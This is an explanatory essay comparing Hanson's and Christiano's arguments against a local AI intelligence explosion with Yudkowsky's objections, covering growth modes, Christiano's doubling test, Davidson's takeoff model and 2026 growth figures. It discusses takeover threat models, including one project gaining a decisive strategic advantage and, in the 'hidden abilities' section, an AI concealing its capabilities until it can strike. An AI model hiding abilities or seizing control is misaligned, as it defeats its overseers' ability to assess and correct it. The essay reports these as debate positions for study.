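# Paul Christiano's continuous-takeoff view and Robin Hanson's case against a local AI explosion

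## The idea of a local intelligence explosion and Hanson's case against it

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from having modest to overwhelming influence on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Berkeley nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that takeoff could begin and end inside a single project. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that this is very unlikely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also doubts Yudkowsky's picture. He expects a *continuous takeoff*, in which slightly weaker AI comes first and has nearly as large an effect. All three have addressed whether one small AI project could outgrow everyone else put together.

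That question is about *locality*, or how far the gains from AI progress stay inside one project, firm or country. People easily confuse it with a question about speed. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the classic measure of speed as the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. A takeoff could be very fast and still happen across the whole economy at once, which is more or less what Hanson expects.

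### The scenario Hanson denies

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a small team whose AI becomes good at AI research. The AI improves its own design, and the improved version finds the next improvement sooner, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The *criticality threshold* is the supposed point at which each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Past this threshold, the project would race ahead and gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This scenario is called a *local intelligence explosion*, or "foom".

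Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to repeat this process many times, keeping the main gains to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

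Hanson thinks the real company closest to UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's research team. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could be this sort of tool set. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

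Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too loose to count. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output turns into its own resources or changes its own structure. A mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build up more cumulative advantage than human tool teams do. They never really settled this point, and much of the later disagreement comes from it.

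### Hanson's four premises

The first premise is that small parts of the world rarely outgrow the world. Hanson repeated it in a 2024 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, who published excerpts with commentary as *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Hanson said that the world as a whole has had the longest runs of exponential growth, while single civilizations and species have had shorter bursts and then declined. A small part grows mainly by trading with the rest, and then the rest grows too.

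The next factor is *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large innovations rather than many small ones. Hanson thinks most of the value of innovation lies in the small ones. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of locomotives. The best locomotives since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency, haven't improved perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total gain.

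Hanson also argues that a mind has no single place to improve, because he takes "intelligence" to be a name for being good at many mental tasks by combining many good modules. A system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better innovator needs thousands of much better ones. That looks like more work than a small project can do. Hanson spent nine years as an AI researcher and says he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

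His book *The Age of Em* lists fifteen reasons of this sort in one paragraph, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. They include that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the sources Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser, who calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the explosion idea, agreed.

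The third premise concerns *spillover*, the spread of one group's innovations to others by copying, trade, publication or staff moves. During the 2008 debate Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the others. Information leaks, shared standards and firms' need for inputs from one another narrow the gap, while cumulative advantage, legal barriers to sharing and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. By 2024 he was saying that the diffusion of innovations typically matters more to economic growth than their invention.

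Finally, Hanson sees nothing about AI that would make it an exception. He pressed this point hardest against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a graph of a single AI project's rise. The curve passes a "human baseline", then a "crossover" after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, and then a "civilization baseline", the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Bostrom thought the climb was more likely to take minutes to days, or months to years, than decades. Both baselines are flat, which Hanson took to mean that the project shares nothing with the world and that the tools for sale elsewhere hardly improve during the climb.

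That reading is a little unfair, since Bostrom's definitions tie both baselines to the present. But Hanson's underlying question still stands. He asks what would give one small project its huge edge when everyone else is also trying to innovate. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that feedback works outside the project nearly as well as inside it. He complained that Bostrom mostly took the explosion for granted and went on to its consequences. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

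### The hard cases

Hanson acknowledges that history contains takeovers. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all traces of any other on Earth. Humans beat the other primates, which he attributes mainly to culture, the ability to copy useful behavior from one another. Farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming. He also grants that nuclear weapons were a big lump of innovation.

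But Hanson sees a trend in these cases. The winners of the farming and industrial transitions gained a much smaller lead over the losers than the first living things did. He thinks this is because information leaked much more easily by then, so that no single village ended up owning agriculture, for example. He takes this as good news about the next transition.

This does qualify the first premise. In Hanson's own account of the farming transition, a few of about four million foragers settled down, and their communities came to make up most of the world's population. So a small part of humanity did outgrow the rest, but it took thousands of years, and the group was a loose collection of communities that any neighbor could imitate or join. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against one *project* taking everything than against a small part of the world, such as a country, doing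 so.

### Growth modes

Hanson expects economic growth to become very fast. His forecast, set out in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, is among the most extreme any economist has made. He divides history into growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, with abrupt jumps between them.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
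| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

He wrote that if another jump of that size came, the world economy would soon double in between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, which is closer to his later wording. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical essay from 2023, quotes that later version, which says that sometime in the next few centuries the economy will probably enter a transition of roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. The most likely cause is an economy that runs mainly on AI.

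Human labor is the scarcest input in a modern economy, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work would remove that shortage, because factories can produce machines faster than parents and schools can produce workers, and because the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Machines that match people at most important mental tasks would be enough, even if no single machine could improve itself.

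A doubling every three months means sixteenfold growth in a year. The boldest forecast that the economists Moll and Imas (2026) discuss in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* is one doubling a year, from an Anthropic researcher. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they still call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable guess. Hanson's view doesn't strictly contradict theirs, since he allows centuries for the jump to arrive, but it would be odd to call him cautious about speed.

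### How much a few transitions can show

Hanson's growth modes rest on very little data. He has figures or rough estimates for three eras, and therefore for two jumps between them. He suggests one or two earlier eras, but to measure these he has to switch from economic output to brain size or the size of the universe. He calls this part very speculative, and told Shapira he was fine with leaving it out.

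No small group ended up with everything when the growth modes of farming and industry arrived. A standard way to turn such a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of past occurrences, adds two to the number of trials, and divides the first sum by the second. Zero cases in two trials gives a one in four chance that it happens with the next growth mode. Counting the rise of humans as a third trial, and as a takeover, raises the chance to two in five. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that two or three transitions are too few to settle how likely a takeover is.

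Hanson gets much lower odds by drawing on a larger class of cases, such as all innovations or all firms, in which a small team almost never comes to dominate. But almost none of those innovations changed the growth rate of the world economy, and he expects the next big one to do so. By his own count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have had that effect.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects, more basically, that nobody has given a rule for when this sort of extrapolation applies. If someone dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, an analyst would work out the blast and its consequences without asking whether the pace of destruction fitted past economic transitions. Hanson replied that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates and appealed only to uncertainty. That is a fair debating point, but it doesn't make his own estimate more reliable.

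### Would AI projects leak?

Yudkowsky's best argument about locality is that the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead, as it should if knowledge produces more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. China grew at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Where there was little contact, the gaps were wide, and pre-Columbian America was far behind Europe when the two met. The even growth that Hanson relies on therefore depends on knowledge spreading, and a project that keeps its improvements inside one machine might open a similarly wide gap.

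Hanson answers that a firm that keeps its improvements secret gives up the money it could earn by selling access to them and spend on the next round. The firm also has to stop every rival from using its key innovation for as long as the explosion lasts. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* counters that a superintelligent system could build a productive economy of its own from scratch. Hanson objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because the system is superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead, so its superintelligence can't explain how it got there.

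Hanson has the stronger argument in that exchange, but his growth forecast weakens his case against a local explosion. Whether an explosion stays local depends on how long rivals take to copy an advance compared with how long the leader takes to double. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a rival a year behind is only about 5% smaller than the leader. If the leader doubles every three months, it is sixteen times larger than a rival a year behind. For Hanson's conclusion to hold, copying would have to speed up nearly as much as growth does. Perhaps it would, since he thinks information leaked more freely with each past transition, but that trend has very few data points. Shapira adds that an innovation could spread inside one large AI in less than a millisecond, so if diffusion matters as much as Hanson says, a single big system has an advantage that no economy of separate firms can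 match.

### The citation test

Hanson named data that could prove him wrong about lumpiness, which is unusual in this debate. Lumpier advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning were an unusually lumpy field, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than citations in other fields are. He expected recent machine learning to look no different from other fields, because the citation distributions for most fields fall on the same curve once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year.

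The test is weaker than it looks, because a curve that is the same in nearly every field may reflect how academics cite more than how knowledge grows. Hanson himself acknowledged that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy its real progress was. He thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence for it. AI Impacts also records his concession that fields may differ "in some more fundamental sense". Citations would also miss thresholds like the one in the development of the first atomic bomb, where many small advances added nothing to the yield until the bomb worked.

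Yudkowsky preferred the example of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go without any human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Hanson granted that the Go programs were a lump, but one in line with others from 70 years of computing. He compared them to one big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He said two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

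Progress might also be lumpy in how much a single system does, even if innovations arrive gradually. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which Hanson wrote in 2019, discusses this possibility in response to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as many narrow services, often from separate firms. Drexler's critics replied that one unified system would outperform them, and pointed to deep learning, where training a single network from end to end had beaten more structured designs. This reminded Hanson of Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. He wrote that firms grow large when their parts need tight coordination, and that smaller firms otherwise tend to be more efficient. He thought AI systems of much wider scope would need more internal structure than the machine learning systems of 2019 had.

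### Hanson's odds since 2008

Hanson has never called a local explosion impossible. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it "wasn't a zero probability scenario" but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated its likelihood. In the 2024 debate he put the chance of AI catastrophe below 1%, arguing that it requires a series of unlikely things to happen together. Shapira counts seven, including a weak system improving itself by many orders of magnitude, its makers failing to stop it, and no other AI noticing and opposing it. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all seven would be about 0.8%.

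The steps are not independent, because makers would be more likely to lose control of a system that improved that much that quickly. Hanson accepted that a common cause could link the steps, but said that anyone who believes in such a cause must say what it is. The figure covers the whole catastrophe, including the AI's bad values, so his odds on a local explosion alone must be higher, though he gave no number for them.

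Hanson does not appear to have revised the argument or the odds in 2025 or 2026. In January 2026 he reshared an older post, *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, which proposes assets that would pay workers if automation suddenly took most jobs. He writes there that it is "not crazy" to think this could happen with little warning. The post broadly fits his 2008 position: the change may come quickly, but it would affect labor markets everywhere, and no single project would control it.

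## Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Hanson's case draws on a good deal of economic history. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* reaches a related conclusion with a much shorter argument, mostly about what people will have built shortly before they build the strongest AI.

### The basic argument

Christiano notes that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. He then claims that the slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims are true, the strongest AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

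Almost nobody disputes the first claim. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript that includes Yudkowsky's running comments on the essay. He grants that people can always find some precursor if they look hard enough. But he calls the second claim a "massively invalid reasoning step", because a precursor with most of the technology may have hardly any of the impact.

Christiano thinks the history of technology supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He wrote that he would be pretty persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting a jump with nuclear weapons.

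He treats recursive self-improvement the same way. An AI slightly worse at AI research can also improve itself, only more slowly. By the time a system is good enough to start the chain reaction Yudkowsky describes, its predecessors will have been speeding up AI research for a while, and other groups will have systems like those predecessors.

This also changes what it would take to dominate the world. Christiano thinks that even the weaker AI he has in mind would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018. But it will arrive later, and will have to compete with whatever everyone else is using by then.

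### Why "slow" means more impact sooner

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", a name that has misled many people, but he thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. He expects it to take years, rather than months or decades, to go from AI that makes the world economy grow by something like 50% a year to AI that makes it grow by 100%. He has compared the process to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

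Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the period before superintelligence. If two people agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff must expect AI to have done more by any earlier date. Scott Alexander draws this as two curves in *davidson on takeoff speeds*, with the "slow" curve above the "fast" one at every point.

Yudkowsky considers this way of putting it disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they may also expect large effects later than he does, counting from today. Christiano lines up the two curves at the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky lines them up at the present, and each is right about his own comparison. Christiano's is useful for predicting what the world will look like when the most dangerous systems arrive, but not how many years away they are.

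If Christiano is right, it will be obvious well in advance that AI will transform the world. Governments will have some time to respond, and researchers will have time to try different approaches to safety. He doesn't find this very comforting, because it would all happen within a few years and people could easily fail to prepare. He also thinks some safety plans would work only in a slow takeoff and others only in a fast one, so a slow takeoff isn't simply safer.

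### The doubling test

To make the disagreement precise, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects a slow takeoff, and likewise expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. Christiano contrasts this with a takeoff in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. At 3000% a year, output doubles roughly every ten weeks.

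Yudkowsky says that contrast misdescribes his view. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, so there would be no period of 3000% growth for anyone to measure. But he would count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the first one-year doubling, and in that case he is confident that no four-year doubling will come before it. He and Christiano therefore disagree about the result of the test.

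### A smooth curve that passes

Christiano's threshold makes the most sense if growth is *hyperbolic*, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. This can happen when a richer economy supports more people or machines, which produce more ideas, and those ideas make the economy more productive.

The simplest hyperbolic curve has output proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of years left before the curve shoots up to infinity. No real economy gets to infinity, so the curve is only a guide to the years before that point. Output doubles each time s halves:

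- The four-year doubling runs from s = 8 to s = 4.
- A two-year doubling runs from s = 4 to s = 2.
- The one-year doubling runs from s = 2 to s = 1.

The four-year doubling is over two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this economy passes the test.

Other hyperbolic curves are steeper or shallower. Their output is proportional to s^(-1/b), where b sets how strongly the growth rate depends on output. Each time output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^b, so it also doubles in the case above, where b = 1.

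On these curves, output doubles when s shrinks by a factor of 2^b. A doubling that takes T years therefore starts at s = T × 2^b / (2^b − 1) and ends at s = T / (2^b − 1). The four-year doubling ends at s = 4 / (2^b − 1), and the one-year doubling starts at s = 2^b / (2^b − 1). The four-year doubling finishes by the time the one-year doubling starts only if 2^b is at most 4, so b can be at most 2. A hyperbolic economy fails the test only if its growth rate more than quadruples with every doubling of output.

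The historical record seems to be well inside that limit. David Roodman fitted a model of this type to world output since 10,000 BC and estimates b at about 0.55. On that curve, the four-year doubling ends almost nine years before output becomes infinite, and the one-year doubling starts about three years before.

Historical growth may not have been hyperbolic, though. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when its key parameter is estimated from more recent data. It also argues that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off phase change, which would be closer to Hanson's growth modes. If the economy moves by occasional jumps, there is much less reason to expect a four-year doubling on the way to the next jump.

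### A smooth curve that fails

An economy can also fail the test without any sudden jump in AI. Suppose AI can do exactly the same work as people, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
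| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output goes from 1.01 to 2 in the first four years, just short of a doubling, and then from 2 to 4 in one year. Takeoff therefore counts as fast, even though AI has improved at a steady rate.

This example is right on the boundary. If human output also grew by 3% a year, the total would rise about 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the economy would pass. If human output stayed flat and AI output quadrupled every year, the total would rise only 1.5-fold in those four years, and the economy would clearly fail. So in this simple model the result mostly depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year, which Christiano's basic argument doesn't settle.

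The failure is also mild. Growth in the table passes through 7%, 20% and 50% rather than jumping from 3% to 3000%. People living through it would have a couple of very strange years, though not four, before the one-year doubling.

Christiano accepts the basic point. In a later discussion he guessed that the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year. But he expected the real takeoff to be slower than the simple model implies, partly because people and AI produce more together than they would separately. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, so AI's growing abilities take longer to produce explosive growth.

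### Is output the right thing to measure?

Christiano chose economic output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. The most serious objection is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that people could lose control of the future before output changes much.

Kokotajlo argues that more capable AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but that the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. To raise output, an AI has to work its way through many industries, while to take control it only has to neutralize its opponents. As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850.

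In a related complaint about regulation, Yudkowsky points out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy caused the delay afterwards. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend even as AI gets much better, until some AI is powerful enough to bypass the institutions that limit growth.

Another, more technical problem is that very different levels of technology can produce almost the same growth figures, because statisticians compare output over time using the prices of a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket (by cost) ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the rest. The same money then buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money still buys only about twice as many.

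Christiano still expects output to accelerate before the point of no return, despite Kokotajlo's argument. He replies that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version exists.

The best argument for output as a measure is that it is hard for an AI to be good at taking over a rich and well-defended world without also being good at things people will pay for. Research, engineering and persuasion are all worth a lot of money, so companies have strong reasons to sell weaker versions of these abilities early. This makes it fairly likely that AI will have changed a great many things before it can take control. It is much less certain that world output will have doubled by then, because that also depends on how quickly ordinary firms and governments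 adopt the available AI. Kokotajlo's objection therefore weakens the output test more than it weakens the basic argument.

### Precedents and odds

Kokotajlo was also the corresponding author of AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which checked whether the world economy had ever failed a scaled-up version of the test. The researchers looked for any period in which output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or fewer.

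They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, when it had never before doubled in 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution isn't one of the cases, so by these figures it was a slow takeoff.

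Christiano conceded that he was wrong to think his threshold was beyond any historical precedent, though he remained somewhat skeptical of the numbers. His skepticism seems reasonable, because the early figures are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person barely changed. Still, two possible failures are enough to show that an economy doesn't have to pass.

Christiano has never been certain that takeoff will be continuous. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says Christiano estimates the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and Christiano himself has said about 30%. He put only 10 to 20% on something like the more extreme world that Yudkowsky expects.

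Later he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this test to between 40 and 50%. But he now put nearly all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary, like the one in the table, and his estimate of the chance of a truly abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. Quoting only the first figure misrepresents his position, because he had become more confident in the idea behind the test even though he was less confident about the test itself.

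He also said the result could depend on how people value AI's work, especially how much AI research is worth compared with other mental work. He suggested watching the revenue of general AI systems. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI becomes transformative, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely.

### Davidson's model

In January 2023, Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a detailed model of how long a continuous takeoff might last. He defined its length as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of it.

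Davidson first estimated how much more *effective compute* developers would need to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts as doubling the computing power. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

He then simulated how quickly developers would cover that distance. They can spend more money, buy better chips or write better algorithms, and AI helps with all three as it takes over more of the research and grows the economy. With his best guesses, the simulated takeoff lasted about 12 years without AI's help and about five years with it. When he ran 10,000 simulations to allow for his uncertainty, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He thought superintelligence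 would probably follow in less than a year.

The simulations also give the speed of economic growth at different points:

| Years before AI can automate all mental work | Median time for world output to double | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | about 170% |

Growth passes through intermediate rates on this path. But if growth rises smoothly between these points, output grows only about 1.8-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the path narrowly fails Christiano's test. This calculation is rough because Davidson took the median separately at each date, and no single simulation has to follow the whole path. The path does fit Davidson's reply to Christiano that takeoff is probably continuous and may still be very fast.

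The model can't show that takeoff will be continuous, because Davidson assumed it would be. He put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6% and adjusted his final estimates to allow for one. He also left out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use, which he says probably makes the growth figures too high. His final estimate kept the median of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

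### World growth in 2026

There is no sign yet of the growth that Christiano's test requires. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% that year, down from 3.5% in 2025. In December, the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development put growth for the year at 3.2% and forecast 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At 3.2% a year, output takes about 22 years to double.

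AI is already affecting these numbers, but largely through spending to build it. IMF economists say the AI boom is offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. The OECD thinks the work AI does could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of people use AI at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't yet reorganized around it. This slow deployment is a problem for Christiano's reply to Kokotajlo, which depends on firms putting new systems to work before much better ones replace them.

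Normal growth in 2026 isn't evidence for or against a slow takeoff by itself, because both sides expect normal growth until AI is much more powerful. But it does leave less time for a slow takeoff by 2030. If the OECD is right about 2027 and 2028, output would have to grow about 37% a year in both 2029 and 2030 to double over the four years ending in 2030. So someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, and expects it to double output within a year, should expect takeoff to fail Christiano's test even if AI improves smoothly.

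## Yudkowsky's objections, Christiano's answers and their forecasts

Yudkowsky expects a takeoff much more abrupt than one that narrowly fails the doubling test. He and Christiano argued about this in a chat channel for much of late 2021, and MIRI published the transcripts.

### Chimps and humans

Yudkowsky's favorite example is our own species. He says chimps have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain but haven't had even 10% of our effect on the world. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander converts the evolutionary gap to AI's timescale. Chimps and humans are about 7 million years apart, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

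Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make an enormous difference to both. Companies do select AI for usefulness, so they would find such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales shoot up when it finally does, but only because of the earlier oversight.

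Yudkowsky replies that what evolution selected for doesn't change what is possible. A few new genes turned an ape into something that could build nuclear plants, so he argues there must be small changes to a mind that make it vastly more general. AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

They then argued about what the change was. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a transcript from September 2021, Christiano said it was mostly brain size. Yudkowsky asked why large dinosaurs, or elephants, whose brains are three to four times heavier than ours, didn't reach human-level intelligence first. He concluded that primates had better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra pointed out that this shows algorithmic progress between dinosaurs and humans, but doesn't show it between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require progress between chimps and humans in the same way, though he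 still expected a good deal of it.

That concession weakens the example, which supports a sudden jump only if something important changed near the end. But Christiano's answer explains only why the human case might not apply to AI, and gives no independent reason to expect smooth progress.

### A missing insight

Yudkowsky also thinks a single idea could separate AI that barely matters from AI that takes over. He compares this to the Wright brothers, whose prototypes before the Flyer weren't planes that flew 80% slower, and to the first atomic pile, which was nearly critical an hour before it sustained a chain reaction but produced almost no power.

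Christiano replies that the Flyer itself hardly mattered. Planes had to get much better first, and as they improved, aviation became an industry with many competitors. He treats the atomic bomb as the most extreme plausible case. Even then, he thinks bombs would have needed a few more years and tens of billions of dollars to offer much more destruction per dollar than other weapons.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a harder case for Christiano. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's 2017 successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five at the rate he estimated. At the start of the discussion he said this was roughly five years ahead of schedule, and by the end he said about ten.

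Christiano answers that very few programmers had been working on Go, mostly alone, before DeepMind brought a large team and far more computing power to it. By contrast, he argues that AI that could transform the economy would be worth so much that people would already have made the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky doubts that investors would fund the system that matters. A trillion dollars could flow into AI while that system is a "weird prototype off to one side". In Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021), he imagines an investor in fast animals. Humans couldn't outrun cheetahs until they could build vehicles, so the investor would have kept backing cheetahs until almost the end. Christiano answers that general AI can attract investment just by helping people design specialized robots, without outperforming them, and that even a mediocre version would be hugely valuable for research.

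They had a small test of this almost at once. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, might falsify Christiano's view. He first put the gain at between tenfold and a hundredfold. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated it at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. Yudkowsky granted Christiano a "Bayes point", a modest piece of evidence, though they never settled the exact size of the gain.

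Christiano could use his rule that jumps happen where few people are working to excuse almost any jump, if he decided afterwards which fields were crowded. To his credit, he set a standard in advance by predicting that whatever leads to transformative AI will have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. So far this looks right, since the strongest models of 2026 come from the biggest labs and descend from the language models of 2021.

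### Regulation and hidden abilities

Yudkowsky's complaint about slow vaccine approval applies to much of the economy. He says a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is nearly worthless on existing roads. A new city built around such cars could profit from them immediately, he says, but nobody is allowed to build one.

Christiano expects explosive growth to start with factories, solar panels, robots, chips and data centers, and thinks it improbable that every country would block all of these. He considers housing and healthcare the wrong places to look for such growth. Cotra added that firms can use AI in their own research and logistics without asking a regulator. Programmers took up AI coding tools without waiting for anyone's approval, which supports both of them on this point. But a boom in software can leave world output almost unchanged, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies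 to the doubling test.

Weaker AI might also go unnoticed because it hides what it can do. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95% of its actions would wait to strike until it could conceal all of them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. His reply seems right for abilities that developers train and measure, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody tests.

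### Self-improvement and the neutron comparison

Christiano's short answer on recursive self-improvement is that AI will be mediocre at it before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied, "Oh, come on," and drew a comparison with a nuclear pile. A pile's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. He said that the output is very different at a factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

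He is right about the gap. If the factor k is below 1, the chain started by one neutron dies out after producing, on average, 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total. If k is above 1, the expected number grows without limit.

| Factor | Expected total from one neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | no limit |

But growth without limit can be very slow. At a growth factor of 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, so after 1,000 generations it is only about 2.7 times as large as the first. For AI improvements, 1,000 generations would take 19 years if each took a week, or six weeks if each took an hour.

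The rate at which the factor rises also matters. If the factor stays at 1.001, 100 generations bring about 10% growth, but if it starts there and rises by 0.001 each generation, they bring about 130-fold growth. Without both numbers, one can therefore infer little about speed from the factor crossing the threshold, and Yudkowsky gives neither in his comparison.

The table also supports Christiano's view. Human researchers keep adding improvements, and if each one eventually leads to one more found by AI, the total doubles. That requires a factor of only 0.5, so AI could double the output of AI research while the factor is still far below the threshold of 1. It is unclear how long the factor would take to climb from 0.5 to 1.

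Yudkowsky thinks takeoff could be very quick. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. That is very short on evolution's timescale, and he puts the equivalent in AI development at a month, or possibly an hour.

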